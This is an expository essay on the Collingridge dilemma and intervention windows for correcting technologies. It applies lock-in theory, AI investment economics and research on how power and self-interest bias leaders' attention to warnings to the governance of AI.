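# Windows for correcting powerful technologies before entrenched interests resist

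## Why new technologies are easy to change early and hard to change late

A society can change a new technology cheaply, but nobody yet knows enough about the harm it may do to justify the change. By the time the harm is plain, people and firms have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British researcher at the University of Aston, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Writers on regulation have used it ever since. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of artificial intelligence, uses it to frame the question of when to act.

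Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it to avoid them. These two conditions, he said, seldom hold at the same time. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restated this as a formal argument. In his version, every technology is at either an early or a late stage, and control fails at both. Control is impossible at the early stage because nobody knows what to change, and by the late stage it is possible in principle but not feasible in practice because change is expensive and slow.

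Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or the drain on oil reserves. Seventy years later the damage was easy to see, but cars had become very hard to change.

Parliamentary records from those years suggest that the ignorance was not total. According to Hansard (1906), the official report of the British Parliament, a Kent MP asked that July about the danger to health and the damage to property from dust thrown up by cars. According to Hansard (1908), another member, Harold Cox, asked whether the government would consider banning from public roads any motor vehicle capable of more than fifteen miles an hour. John Burns, the minister responsible, agreed that high speed helped to raise dust and wear out roads. Members of Parliament therefore knew of one harm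 and a possible remedy, but they did not foresee the harms that later mattered most. One of those was lead, and it is unclear whether a speed cap meant to reduce dust would have done anything about it.

### The information problem and the power problem

The dilemma combines two problems that need different remedies. The information problem is that nobody can predict a technology's effects well until many people use it. The power problem is that once many people use it, those who would lose from a change can often prevent or delay it. More research eases the information problem but may do nothing for the power problem, because a government can know exactly what is wrong with a technology and still lack the votes, legal authority or staff to fix it. What follows is mainly about the power problem.

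The information problem is probably milder than Collingridge claimed. Croy objects that knowledge comes by degrees. Nobody in 1908 could forecast the effects of the petrol car, but people in 1990 could forecast those of an electric car much better because they had eighty years of experience with cars. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of four decades of environmental and safety regulation, the law professor Parson adds that a new machine often does damage in ways regulators already understand, such as through fumes from burning fuel.

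The power problem has more than one source. Collingridge stressed that technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Parson emphasizes the constituencies that gather around a product and want it to continue. Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and easy for particular people to capture, while its harms tend to be delayed and diffuse and to fall on the public at large. The winners therefore know who they are early, perhaps decades before the losers do. *Entrenchment* is the growth of investments, habits, dependence and interests that together make a technology hard to change.

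Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, calls the Collingridge dilemma in a sense a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. But speed is only part of the difficulty, because even a faster legislature couldn't pass a law if the industry concerned had the votes to block it.

The two problems are also connected. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers and the industry. Policymakers learn about harm mostly by watching a technology in use, so they learn faster as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry more political influence, which it uses to shape the rules, so policymakers become less able to act on what they learn. Callander proposes this mechanism without estimating how fast policymakers learn or how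 fast the industry gains influence.

Interests can also affect what policymakers know, so some of what looks like ignorance can be an effect of power. Callander cites work with Li in which the firms developing AI know more about its possible harms than policymakers do, and policymakers struggle to extract that knowledge because the firms hope to profit. Parson describes a similar pattern in a 1993 paper on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. When nobody is sure how large a catch a fish stock can sustain, political pressure pushes the estimate upwards.

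### The intervention window

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late". Without clearer definitions, people can't use the dilemma to work out how long they have to change a technology, so more exact terms are useful.

A *correction* is a change to a technology, its use or its ownership that someone imposes or agrees to because of harm or risk. Cleaner engines are a correction to the car, and so is a speed limit. *Controllers* are the firms, owners and officials who decide how to build a technology and what to use it for. *Control cost* is Collingridge's term for what it costs to remedy a decision that turns out to be mistaken, as Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report. Entrenchment raises it. (Croy quotes a passage in which Collingridge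 seems to use the same phrase for the price of keeping a system controllable in the first place. That is a different thing, and the term does not cover it here.)

The *intervention window* is the period in which people know enough to justify a correction and still have the power to impose it. The idea owes much to the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who argued in *A Dangerous Master* (2015) that every technology passes through inflection points, when a small change of course eventually leads to a very different destination. He rejected the "simplistic binary logic" that it is always either too soon or too late to intervene. One of his examples is the US Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that nobody could patent human genes. Wallach reports that people at the time believed patents already covered 44 per cent of them. The ruling corrected a problem of ownership well after interests in gene patents had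 formed.

The window opens when there is enough evidence to act and closes when resistance to a correction exceeds the capacity to act. Capacity means the technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and ability to build political support that Parson lists as necessary for control. If resistance exceeds capacity before there is enough evidence, the window never opens. The table gives dates for three imaginary technologies, in years from launch.

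| Imaginary technology | Evidence suffices | Resistance exceeds capacity | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to entrench | Year 10 | Year 30 | 20 years |
| Quick to entrench | Year 10 | Year 13 | 3 years |
| Quick to entrench, slow to show its harm | Year 25 | Year 13 | Never opens |

No one could have acted in time on good evidence about the technology in the bottom row. They would have had to act on weaker evidence and risk correcting something harmless.

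The dates when a window for correction opens and closes are not fixed. The window opens earlier if a society demands less proof before acting. When it closes depends as much on the capacity to act as on resistance, and a closed window can reopen. A disaster or an election sometimes creates a *policy window*, a short period in which a stalled law can pass. Slower changes can also let such a law pass. In Parson's account of pollution control, advocates of regulation often lose the first round or two and win later, because the growing harm makes their case easier to argue and technical progress makes the remedy cheaper.

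The window for correcting a technology can also close without anyone resisting. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) uses the analogy of a pandemic, in which closing borders works far better before a disease has spread than afterwards, however willing everyone is by then. The same may be true of AI systems that spread quickly and set off chains of further effects. In that case, the case for acting would weaken even as information about the systems improved. Regulators might still have the authority to order a correction, but it would be less effective for reasons unrelated to industry lobbying.

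### From wealth to a closed window

The worry about powerful technologies adds a claim about money to Collingridge's dilemma. As an argument it has four links:

1. A successful technology makes its controllers rich.
2. Wealth makes them less receptive to warnings.
3. Wealth also buys them political influence.
4. Influence closes the intervention window.

Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a version of this argument in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei writes that there are trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI, so much that even the simplest measures have difficulty overcoming it, and calls this "the trap". The passage is about governments failing to impose restraints, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning that so much money and power would tempt the industry's own leaders to play down the risks.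 The two claims need separate evidence, because the first is about influence over rules and the second is about candour and attention inside companies.

A technology can be corrected either because those who control it agree to the change or because somebody imposes it on them. Controllers who ignore warnings won't agree, and those with political influence can block an imposed change, but a correction fails altogether only if both routes fail. A government may be strong enough to overrule an industry that ignores every warning, and an industry with enough influence to block legislation may still decide to change its product. Willingness is not always enough, though. Amodei argues that if one company declined to build powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast, so a controller in that position might take a warning entirely seriously and still carry on.

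Each link in this chain can fail on its own. The profits may arrive too late to matter. Parson describes how biologists in the 1970s worked under a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments when the risk still lay in research, not in products on sale. People who control a technology may also keep listening after it makes them rich. Amodei reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold during a year when the company spoke up for regulation. But a company's account of its own candour is weak evidence, and the figure shows at most that speaking up did not drive investors away.

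Money may also fail to bring political influence. Callander notes that political power does not rise in proportion to market power, because it also depends on how many votes an industry can deliver, where those votes are and how much the public sympathizes with it. Even influential industries may fail to prevent correction. The owners of gene patents lost in court, and car makers eventually faced regulation, though only after they had put millions of polluting vehicles on the road.

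A window may also close without anyone having grown rich, in which case the four-link argument does not explain why it closed. Genus and Stirling list several obstacles that Collingridge thought made societies slow to respond, including two that do not depend on wealth. One is competition between firms or nations, which can narrow attention to a single line of development until nobody looks at the alternatives. The other is dogmatism among the experts and organisations committed to a technology. An industry's resistance to correction is therefore poor support for the four-link argument on its own. A good test would need evidence that resistance grew with wealth, and that it would have been weaker if the same technology had earned its controllers less.

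*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation, points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insoluble. He gave up on early prediction and tried to keep technologies correctable, chiefly by favoring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Parson likewise holds that history refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which control is never possible, and notes that Collingridge drew mainly on experience from the 1960s and 1970s, notably with nuclear power. Callander calls the race between regulators and the AI industry a hard but not intractable problem.

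Genus and Stirling credit Collingridge with seeing that strong interests shape which technologies a society gets and keeps. But they find that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could press their objections effectively against far more powerful opponents.

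## How a technology becomes costly to change

A technology can become hard to change without any lobbying or bad faith. Railway companies, typists and motorists each make a sensible choice given what other people have already chosen, and together those choices become something nobody can easily reverse. Some of the resistance that looks like an industry protecting its profits would therefore exist even if the industry did not lobby.

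### Equipment, habits and dependence

Money already spent is the simplest reason a technology becomes costly to change. The owner of an old machine compares the cost of running it with the full cost of buying and running a new one, so an inferior machine can stay in use for years. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of how past choices constrain present ones, Puffert treats this as the least interesting case because it ends when the machine wears out.

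When products have to work together, the standard they share can outlast any single machine. No railway still runs the track or rolling stock of the early nineteenth century, but more than half the world's routes keep the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches that George Stephenson brought from a coal tramway near Newcastle. Wheels have to fit the track, so a railway that replaces one buys to match the other. Puffert reports that many engineers would now choose a broader gauge but don't think the gain would justify the cost of converting. Spain has kept a gauge different from that of France, with conversion estimated to cost $5 billion.

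Network effects, where each user of a product gains when other people use it too, also make a technology costly to change. New railways nearly always used the same gauge as the lines they joined, even when their engineers favoured another. Habits have a similar effect. According to the economist Paul David, typing schools first taught touch-typing on the QWERTY keyboard, so employers bought QWERTY machines to suit the typists, and new typists learned QWERTY to suit the employers. People also come to depend on what a technology supplies. A household that has installed electric heating suffers from a shortage of electricity that it would not have noticed before.

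### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur modeled how such effects can decide between two technologies. He described the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks A or B and keeps it. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Every adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next person who chooses it, for instance because its makers learn from experience. Nobody owns or promotes either technology, so the model contains no vested interests.

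Consider somebody who prefers B. Let *p* be the extra value that this person would get from B if both technologies had equally many users, and let *g* be the gain from each earlier adopter. If A has *n*<sub>A</sub> users and B has *n*<sub>B</sub>, A's larger following is worth *g* × (*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>) to the newcomer. The newcomer chooses A when that exceeds *p*, which means when

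*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > *p* / *g*.

With a preference of 10 and a gain of 0.5 per adopter, the critical lead is 10 / 0.5 = 20 users. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and vice versa.

While neither technology is more than 20 users ahead, each new user chooses the one they prefer. The lead moves up or down by one with each choice, like a tally of coin tosses, and eventually passes 20. After that, every new user chooses the leader, so the lead keeps growing. This is *lock-in*, the state in which users keep choosing a technology because others already have, even if an alternative would serve them better. An observer who knew everyone's preferences but not the order in which they arrived could predict that one technology would dominate the market, but not which one.

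By the standard mathematics of random walks, it takes an average of 21 × 21 = 441 adopters for one side to get 21 ahead. If the gain per adopter were 0.05, the critical lead would be 200 and the average wait about 40,000 adopters. With strong network effects, a society therefore has much less experience of a technology before its alternatives disappear.

Reversing the outcome costs more as the lead grows. The table uses the same numbers to show how large a subsidy B would need to attract the next adopter.

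| A's lead in users | To attract someone who prefers B | To attract someone who prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Any subsidy | More than 20 |
| 40 | More than 10 | More than 30 |
| 100 | More than 40 | More than 60 |
| 200 | More than 90 | More than 110 |

Lock-in makes a technology harder to control even when nobody resists. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies have no effect after lock-in, while a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the leading technology altogether. A government that wants both the leading technology and its rival to survive therefore has a very narrow range of useful subsidies.

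Competing technologies can share a market if the gains from experience level off. Arthur expected this of most ways of generating power, since many become more expensive as their use grows. Hydroelectric companies, for example, run out of good sites for dams.

### The dispute over inefficient lock-in

In the example above, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur gave another in which the market settles on the worse one. The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten adopters and B's by 3, so B would overtake A after thirty adoptions. But the first person chooses A because its payoff is higher at the time. That makes A more attractive to the second person, and so on, so no one adopts B.

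Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that this result depends on ignoring foresight and ownership. Adopters who foresee that B will be better in the end, and who will share in the later gains, have a reason to choose it now. An owner of B can sell it below cost to the first users and recover the loss from later ones. Since B creates more wealth in total, its owner can afford to outbid the owner of A.

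Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that past choices constrain present ones, and that people come to regret choices they made in ignorance. They doubted that markets often stay with a technology when people know of a better one and could switch for less than the switch is worth. The famous examples turned out to be weak. According to Puffert, they showed that dramatic claims for the Dvorak keyboard, a rival to QWERTY, rested on dubious experiments, and they cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10 per cent. Puffert accepts Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion that the benefits of switching would not cover the costs. They also argue that VHS video recorders beat Sony's Betamax because consumers wanted the longer playing time.

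Part of the reply was that the critics had attacked a claim few people had made. David argued in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that history can determine an outcome without any market failure, and that markets can fail for other reasons. Puffert adds that the interesting cases usually involve poor foresight. A technology may win before anyone knows what its rivals could have become, so an owner who might have rescued a better rival has no reason to try.

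British coal wagons are better evidence for lock-in than keyboards. Small, antiquated wagons stayed on the railways until the mid-twentieth century. Puffert cites estimates by Scott that larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons, and many of those belonged to collieries. Regulations also obliged the railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The small wagons disappeared only after the government had nationalised both the railways and the collieries. The change of ownership removed most of the cost of switching, which had come from the regulations as much as from the wagons.

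Liebowitz and Margolis give good reasons to doubt that users are often stuck with a bad product. Their argument is weaker when a technology harms people who don't use it. The maker of a cleaner engine can't charge the public for cleaner air, so it gains little by subsidising early buyers for the public's benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis also decline to call a choice inefficient if nobody could have known better when making it. That may be right as economics, but Collingridge's dilemma concerns those same choices, and being reasonable at the time doesn't make them easier to reverse.

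### Building ahead of demand

Investors and planners can also entrench a technology before its users depend on it. Collingridge called one form of this the "hedging circle", and his main example was energy. As Genus and Stirling describe it, planners forecast high demand as a precaution, because they see error mainly as supplying too little. They build power stations to match the forecast, consumers use more energy because it is plentiful, and the forecast appears to have been right. Throughout, saving energy or building smaller and more varied plants looks riskier, although nobody has tested these alternatives.

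Collingridge also listed signs that a technology will be inflexible: long lead times, large units, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Large units can be cheap to run once they work, but if building them was a mistake, the mistake takes years to show, and by then most of the money has been spent. A system of many small units gives up some economies of scale, but its owners can change it one unit at a time.

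AI data centres have all of these features. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion. Many existing data centres would need extensive refitting to house the new equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh projects about $10.3 trillion of US investment between 2025 and 2032, some of it in projects that will finish after 2032. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the American canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecommunications booms.

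The hedging circle may have begun here too. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes the investment to both current and expected future demand for AI services. If demand fell short, the owners of idle data centres would have a strong reason to cut prices. Customers might then build their businesses around cheap computing, and the original forecasts would appear correct. Collingridge's theory predicts this, but the boom is too recent to have tested it.

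### What could be undone in AI

A data centre is easier to abandon before it is built than after. Once it is built, how long it commits its owner depends on the part. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical campus, but better chips soon make it obsolete, so that commitment fades unless the owner reinvests. Buildings and power connections last longer but could serve other kinds of computing. Van Nieuwerburgh identifies their uncertain resale value as one of the risks.

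Those losses would spread well beyond the technology companies. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will pass $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020, and exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies now rely more on leases, joint ventures and debt, so banks, private lenders and property investors share the risk. Whatever their views on AI, they would all lose money if a correction left data centres empty.

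A halt to the AI boom looks affordable for the US economy as a whole. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts spending on data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, he estimates that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Construction and the accompanying rise in share prices had together raised it by about 0.6 per cent. If the boom ended and the AI share gains vanished, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, far short of a recession.

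That estimate is probably low. As Furman notes in *What If?*, the model handles the financial system poorly and can understate the effects of a shock. The calculation also leaves out any productivity that AI adds, so it gives the cost of ending an investment boom, not of taking AI away from people who use it.

Much more is at stake in share prices. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from July 2026, reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depends on "the AI narrative" and that the same shares make up a record third of US wealth. The wealth figure looks too high, because the two figures together would mean that the whole stock market makes up more than four-fifths of US wealth, leaving little for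 houses and other assets. Axios may have counted all shares, not only those tied to AI. Even so, many households would notice a fall in AI stocks, and a government could not easily compensate them. A long halt to development might cause such a fall, but a modest corrective measure such as compulsory testing need not.

No amount of money can undo the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can change the model for everyone or withdraw it. Once the company publishes them, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines, and the company can't delete the copies. Axios describes Chinese open-weight models as pushing advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. A state could still forbid firms to host or sell a particular model, which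 would reduce its use, mainly among people who obey the law, but existing copies would remain.

Yet relatively few Americans depend on these models so far. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6 per cent of consumers who use AI used open-source models, although use of these models has recently grown a lot on platforms that direct requests to cheap models. Entrenchment and irreversibility therefore don't always occur together. A government could largely succeed in banning a popular closed model, though the ban would greatly disrupt its users. Banning a little-used open model might disrupt almost no one but still leave copies with the people the government most worried about.

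### Slow adoption by businesses

Investors have committed themselves to AI faster than businesses have reorganised around it. About 18 per cent of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data reported in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). Surveys of senior managers produce much higher figures. In a four-country survey summarised in American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69 per cent of businesses said they used AI, but a business can say this even if it uses AI only a little. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and called adoption "widespread but shallow". Carollo and colleagues likewise find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

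Economists told Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve that firms, not the technology, set the pace of AI adoption, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). Adoption is slow partly because firms have to train workers and reorganise production before AI pays off, as Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) point out in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*. The same work would make a later correction expensive. A firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft letters can go back to drafting them by hand, but one that has redesigned its departments around AI would have to pay for a second reorganisation.

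Shallow use thus keeps AI easier to control for now, at least on the users' side, but this may not last. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) cites a survey in which 55 per cent of people in the United States reported using AI by August 2025, and notes that AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did at a comparable stage. Individuals are also adopting AI ahead of their employers. Allen reports that about 41 per cent used generative AI for work in November 2025, more than twice the share of firms that the Census Bureau counted as adopters, so some workers may be forming habits before their managers have made any decisions about AI.

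## Whether wealth and power make developers less willing to hear warnings

Equipment and habits would make a technology hard to change even if its controllers took every warning seriously. The four-link argument also includes the claim that wealthy controllers won't take warnings seriously. Researchers can't test this by randomly assigning wealth to heads of firms, so they have studied two related questions: whether feeling powerful makes people discount advice, and whether people come to believe what it is in their interest to believe.

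### Power and advice

In a typical experiment on advice, a participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate and then has a chance to revise. The *weight on advice* measures how far the participant moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that a university charges $20,000, sees an adviser's figure of $30,000 and settles on $22,000, they have given the advice a weight of 0.2. A weight of 0.5 usually works best when neither person knows more than the other, but most people give advice less weight than that.

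In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), See, Morrison and colleagues tested whether power makes people give advice even less weight. Two of their four studies measured how much power people already felt they had. Among 63 undergraduates who estimated tuition fees, those who felt more powerful in their dealings with others gave advice less weight, with a correlation of −0.33. The other study surveyed 208 people about to start business school, and their colleagues rated how readily they took advice at work. Here the correlation with power was only −0.09, which could easily be chance. The association became statistically significant, at −0.12 in standardised terms, only after the researchers adjusted for sex, time spent working together and how good a leader the colleagues thought the person was.

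The remaining two studies made participants feel more or less powerful by having them write for a few minutes about a time when they had power over others or a time when they lacked it. Participants could then revise earlier estimates. Among 254 adults guessing the value of coins in jars, the weight on advice was 0.19 after writing about power, 0.28 after writing about powerlessness and 0.26 after writing about recent meals. Among 126 undergraduates, it was 0.19 in the power group and 0.25 in the powerlessness group. The undergraduates in the power group also made larger errors in their final answers, averaging $10,015 against $8,748, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). In all four studies, people with more power were more confident in their own judgement, and See and colleagues attributed part of the discounting of advice to that confidence.

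*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) used a similar writing task and found much larger effects. In an experiment with 132 students, powerful students gave advice a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.63 for powerless students. In another experiment, with 199 students, some were told that their adviser ranked in the top 5 per cent of earlier performers. Powerful students ignored this expert completely in 56 per cent of their estimates, compared with under 7 per cent for powerless students.

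Tost and colleagues suggest that powerful people ignore expert advice because they see the expert as a rival. To test this, they had 202 adults write about having power, and told some that they would later compete against their adviser and others that they would work together. Those who expected to compete ignored expert advice in 39 per cent of estimates, compared with 15 per cent for those who expected to cooperate. If the same is true in business, the head of a firm might listen to a safety researcher on the staff but dismiss the same point from a competitor or a campaigner.

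### Doubts about the power experiments

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Writing about power instead of powerlessness lowered the weight people gave to advice by 0.06 to 0.09 in one set of experiments and by 0.49 in the most striking experiment of the other. The smaller figures are safer to rely on, because a few minutes of writing seems unlikely to change anyone's judgement by as much as 0.49.

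Even those may be too high. Some researchers have questioned whether the effects of this writing task replicate. An article co-written by the psychologist Galinsky, whose earlier work both teams drew on, describes four experiments in which the effects shrank or reversed when people found it hard to recall a time when they had power. The article presents this as one reason why replications fail. That may be right, but an effect that depends on how easily a memory comes to mind is a weak basis for predictions about chief executives. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a failed replication of a related experiment on power and ambivalence, though that experiment did not concern advice.

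The larger results also come from a paper co-authored by Francesca Gino, whose other work is in dispute. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 after allegations of research fraud, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any misconduct, according to Byrne's *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). The advice paper is not among the four that the blog Data Colada challenged in 2023. The Many Co-Authors project asked Gino's 143 collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from, and it publishes their answers without vetting them. None of this shows anything wrong with the advice paper, but its results need an independent replication before anyone relies on them.

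### Beliefs that follow interests

Heads of AI firms have power, but they also stand to gain if the warnings are wrong, and research on self-serving judgement bears more directly on that. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 MBA students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accurate guesses. They then had half an hour to settle while their legal fees mounted.

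In the 26 pairs that bargained in the ordinary way, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. The students had every reason to guess honestly. Their guesses differed because they had come to believe different things after reading the same papers.

The other 23 pairs first listed the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676 on average, and just one pair failed to settle. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had not helped, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. A chief executive who has read about self-serving bias may therefore be as prone to it as one who hasn't. A firm might reduce the bias more by making its managers write out the case against their own product.

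Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study that found the bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research also found it in lawyers who represented one side.

The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated an earlier version of the lawsuit experiment, in which some people learned which side they were on before reading the evidence and others only afterwards. As in the original, those who knew their side first settled less often. But the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful, though it might be fairer to say that it reproduced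 the direction of the effect but not its size.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman compared public statements with private beliefs. They assigned participants to one side of a deal over a company and asked what the company was worth. Participants' public valuations favoured their own side, and so did their private valuations, even though they earned more if the private ones were accurate. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman concluded that participants believed their own biased figures. Penalties for lying would therefore not have helped.

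### What securitisation managers did with their own money

The American housing crash provides field evidence of the same kind. Before the crash, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them on. Many people later suspected that managers in this business had seen the crash coming and kept quiet while they collected bonuses.

Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested that suspicion in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by tracing the personal property dealings of about 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. They compared them with similar numbers of lawyers and of financial analysts who didn't cover housing. A manager who expected a crash would have sold, or at least put off buying. On average the managers did neither between 2004 and 2006, and some groups aggressively increased their holdings by buying second homes or moving somewhere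 more expensive.

A family that expects a slump may still keep its house because moving is a nuisance, but it can easily postpone buying a second home. The managers' second-home purchases are therefore good evidence that the average manager did not privately foresee the crash. They don't show that working in securitisation caused the optimism, since people who were already hopeful about housing may have been more likely to take the job. They also don't show what the heads of the banks believed.

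### How denial spreads through a firm

The economist Roland Bénabou explained in *Groupthink* (2013) how a whole organisation could come to believe something that its members had the information to reject. In his model, people enjoy expected gains and dread expected losses before either arrives. Dread gives them a reason to dismiss bad news, but acting on a false belief leaves them worse off later.

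In a simplified version with invented numbers, a firm's employees are working on a project. If they all work on it, each will gain 10 if the project is sound and lose 10 if it is unsound. One-fifth of each person's gain or loss depends on their own work and four-fifths on their colleagues' work. The effort of working takes 1.5 off a person's payoff. Before the outcome, people also feel a quarter of the gain or loss they expect.

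A warning arrives that the project is unsound, and it is correct. Each employee can accept it and stop work, or dismiss it and carry on. Let *k* be the share of colleagues who dismiss it. For an employee who does the same:

- pleasant anticipation is worth a quarter of 10, or 2.5
- effort costs 1.5
- the employee's own misdirected work loses 2
- the employee escapes the dread of what colleagues are about to lose on everyone's behalf. That loss is 8*k*, so the dread would have been 2*k*.

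The loss of 8*k* arrives whatever this employee believes, so it makes no difference to the choice. The net gain from denial is

2.5 − 1.5 − 2 + 2*k* = 2*k* − 1.

When all the colleagues face facts, *k* is 0 and the net benefit of denial is −1, so nobody has a reason to start. When all of them are in denial, *k* is 1 and the net benefit is 1, so anyone still facing facts has a reason to join them. The tipping point is at *k* = 1/2. Two firms with the same staff and the same warning could settle into opposite beliefs and stay there.

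Denial is contagious here because colleagues who carry on are doing harm, which makes the truth harder to face. If their work on a disappointing project were still mildly useful to everyone, their optimism would make the truth easier to face, and others would have less reason to deny it. Bénabou also found that both realism and denial spread from the top of a hierarchy down, because employees have more to fear from their leaders' mistakes than leaders do from their employees' mistakes.

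In the model, wealth matters because it raises the stakes. If each person could gain or lose 20 from the project for the same effort, the net gain from denial becomes 5 − 1.5 − 4 + 4*k*, or 4*k* − 0.5, and the tipping point falls from one-half of colleagues to one-eighth. Only wealth that still depends on the project has this effect. A founder who has sold most of their shares has less to dread, and so does an engineer who could easily find another job. The model shows that denial can spread among people who know better, but not that it has spread in any particular firm.

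Collingridge put more of the blame on experts. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought that people whose careers depend on an entrenched technology find ways to avoid criticism of it, especially where there is little outside scrutiny or the scrutineers are not independent. He argued that experts who work on commission for large organisations and governments tend to be too optimistic and to neglect the human side of a technology. A whole field can also come to rely on one or two authorities. Genus and Stirling mention the Kehoe problem, named after the leading expert on lead in the 1930s, who was funded by industry and whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge wanted institutions to expect experts to disagree and to expose their claims to criticism, rather than look for experts without opinions. Under those conditions, he saw nothing wrong with scientists acting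 as advocates.

### Four explanations for the same silence

Suppose a firm's leaders used to talk about the dangers of its technology and no longer do. Self-serving belief is one possible reason. The table lists four, with evidence that would point to each.

| Explanation | What has happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Interests have altered what the leaders think | Their private forecasts become rosier after they acquire a stake, without new evidence about the risk |
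| Strategic silence | The leaders are still worried but don't say so | Internal documents or anonymous answers are gloomier than public statements, or leaders quietly protect their own money |
| Departure of the worried | Individuals think what they always thought, but those who worried have left | The average view at the firm shifts while the views of those who stay do not |
| Sincere disagreement | The leaders have looked at the evidence and find the risk small | Equally well-informed people with nothing at stake agree with them, and the leaders change their minds when the evidence changes |

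The explanations can combine. A firm that dismisses critics, or has departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, may lose some worried employees and silence others. But the explanations call for different remedies. Legal protection for whistleblowers helps employees who know something alarming and are afraid to say it, but does little at a firm where everyone is convinced that the product is safe. If the disagreement is sincere, there may be nothing to remedy.

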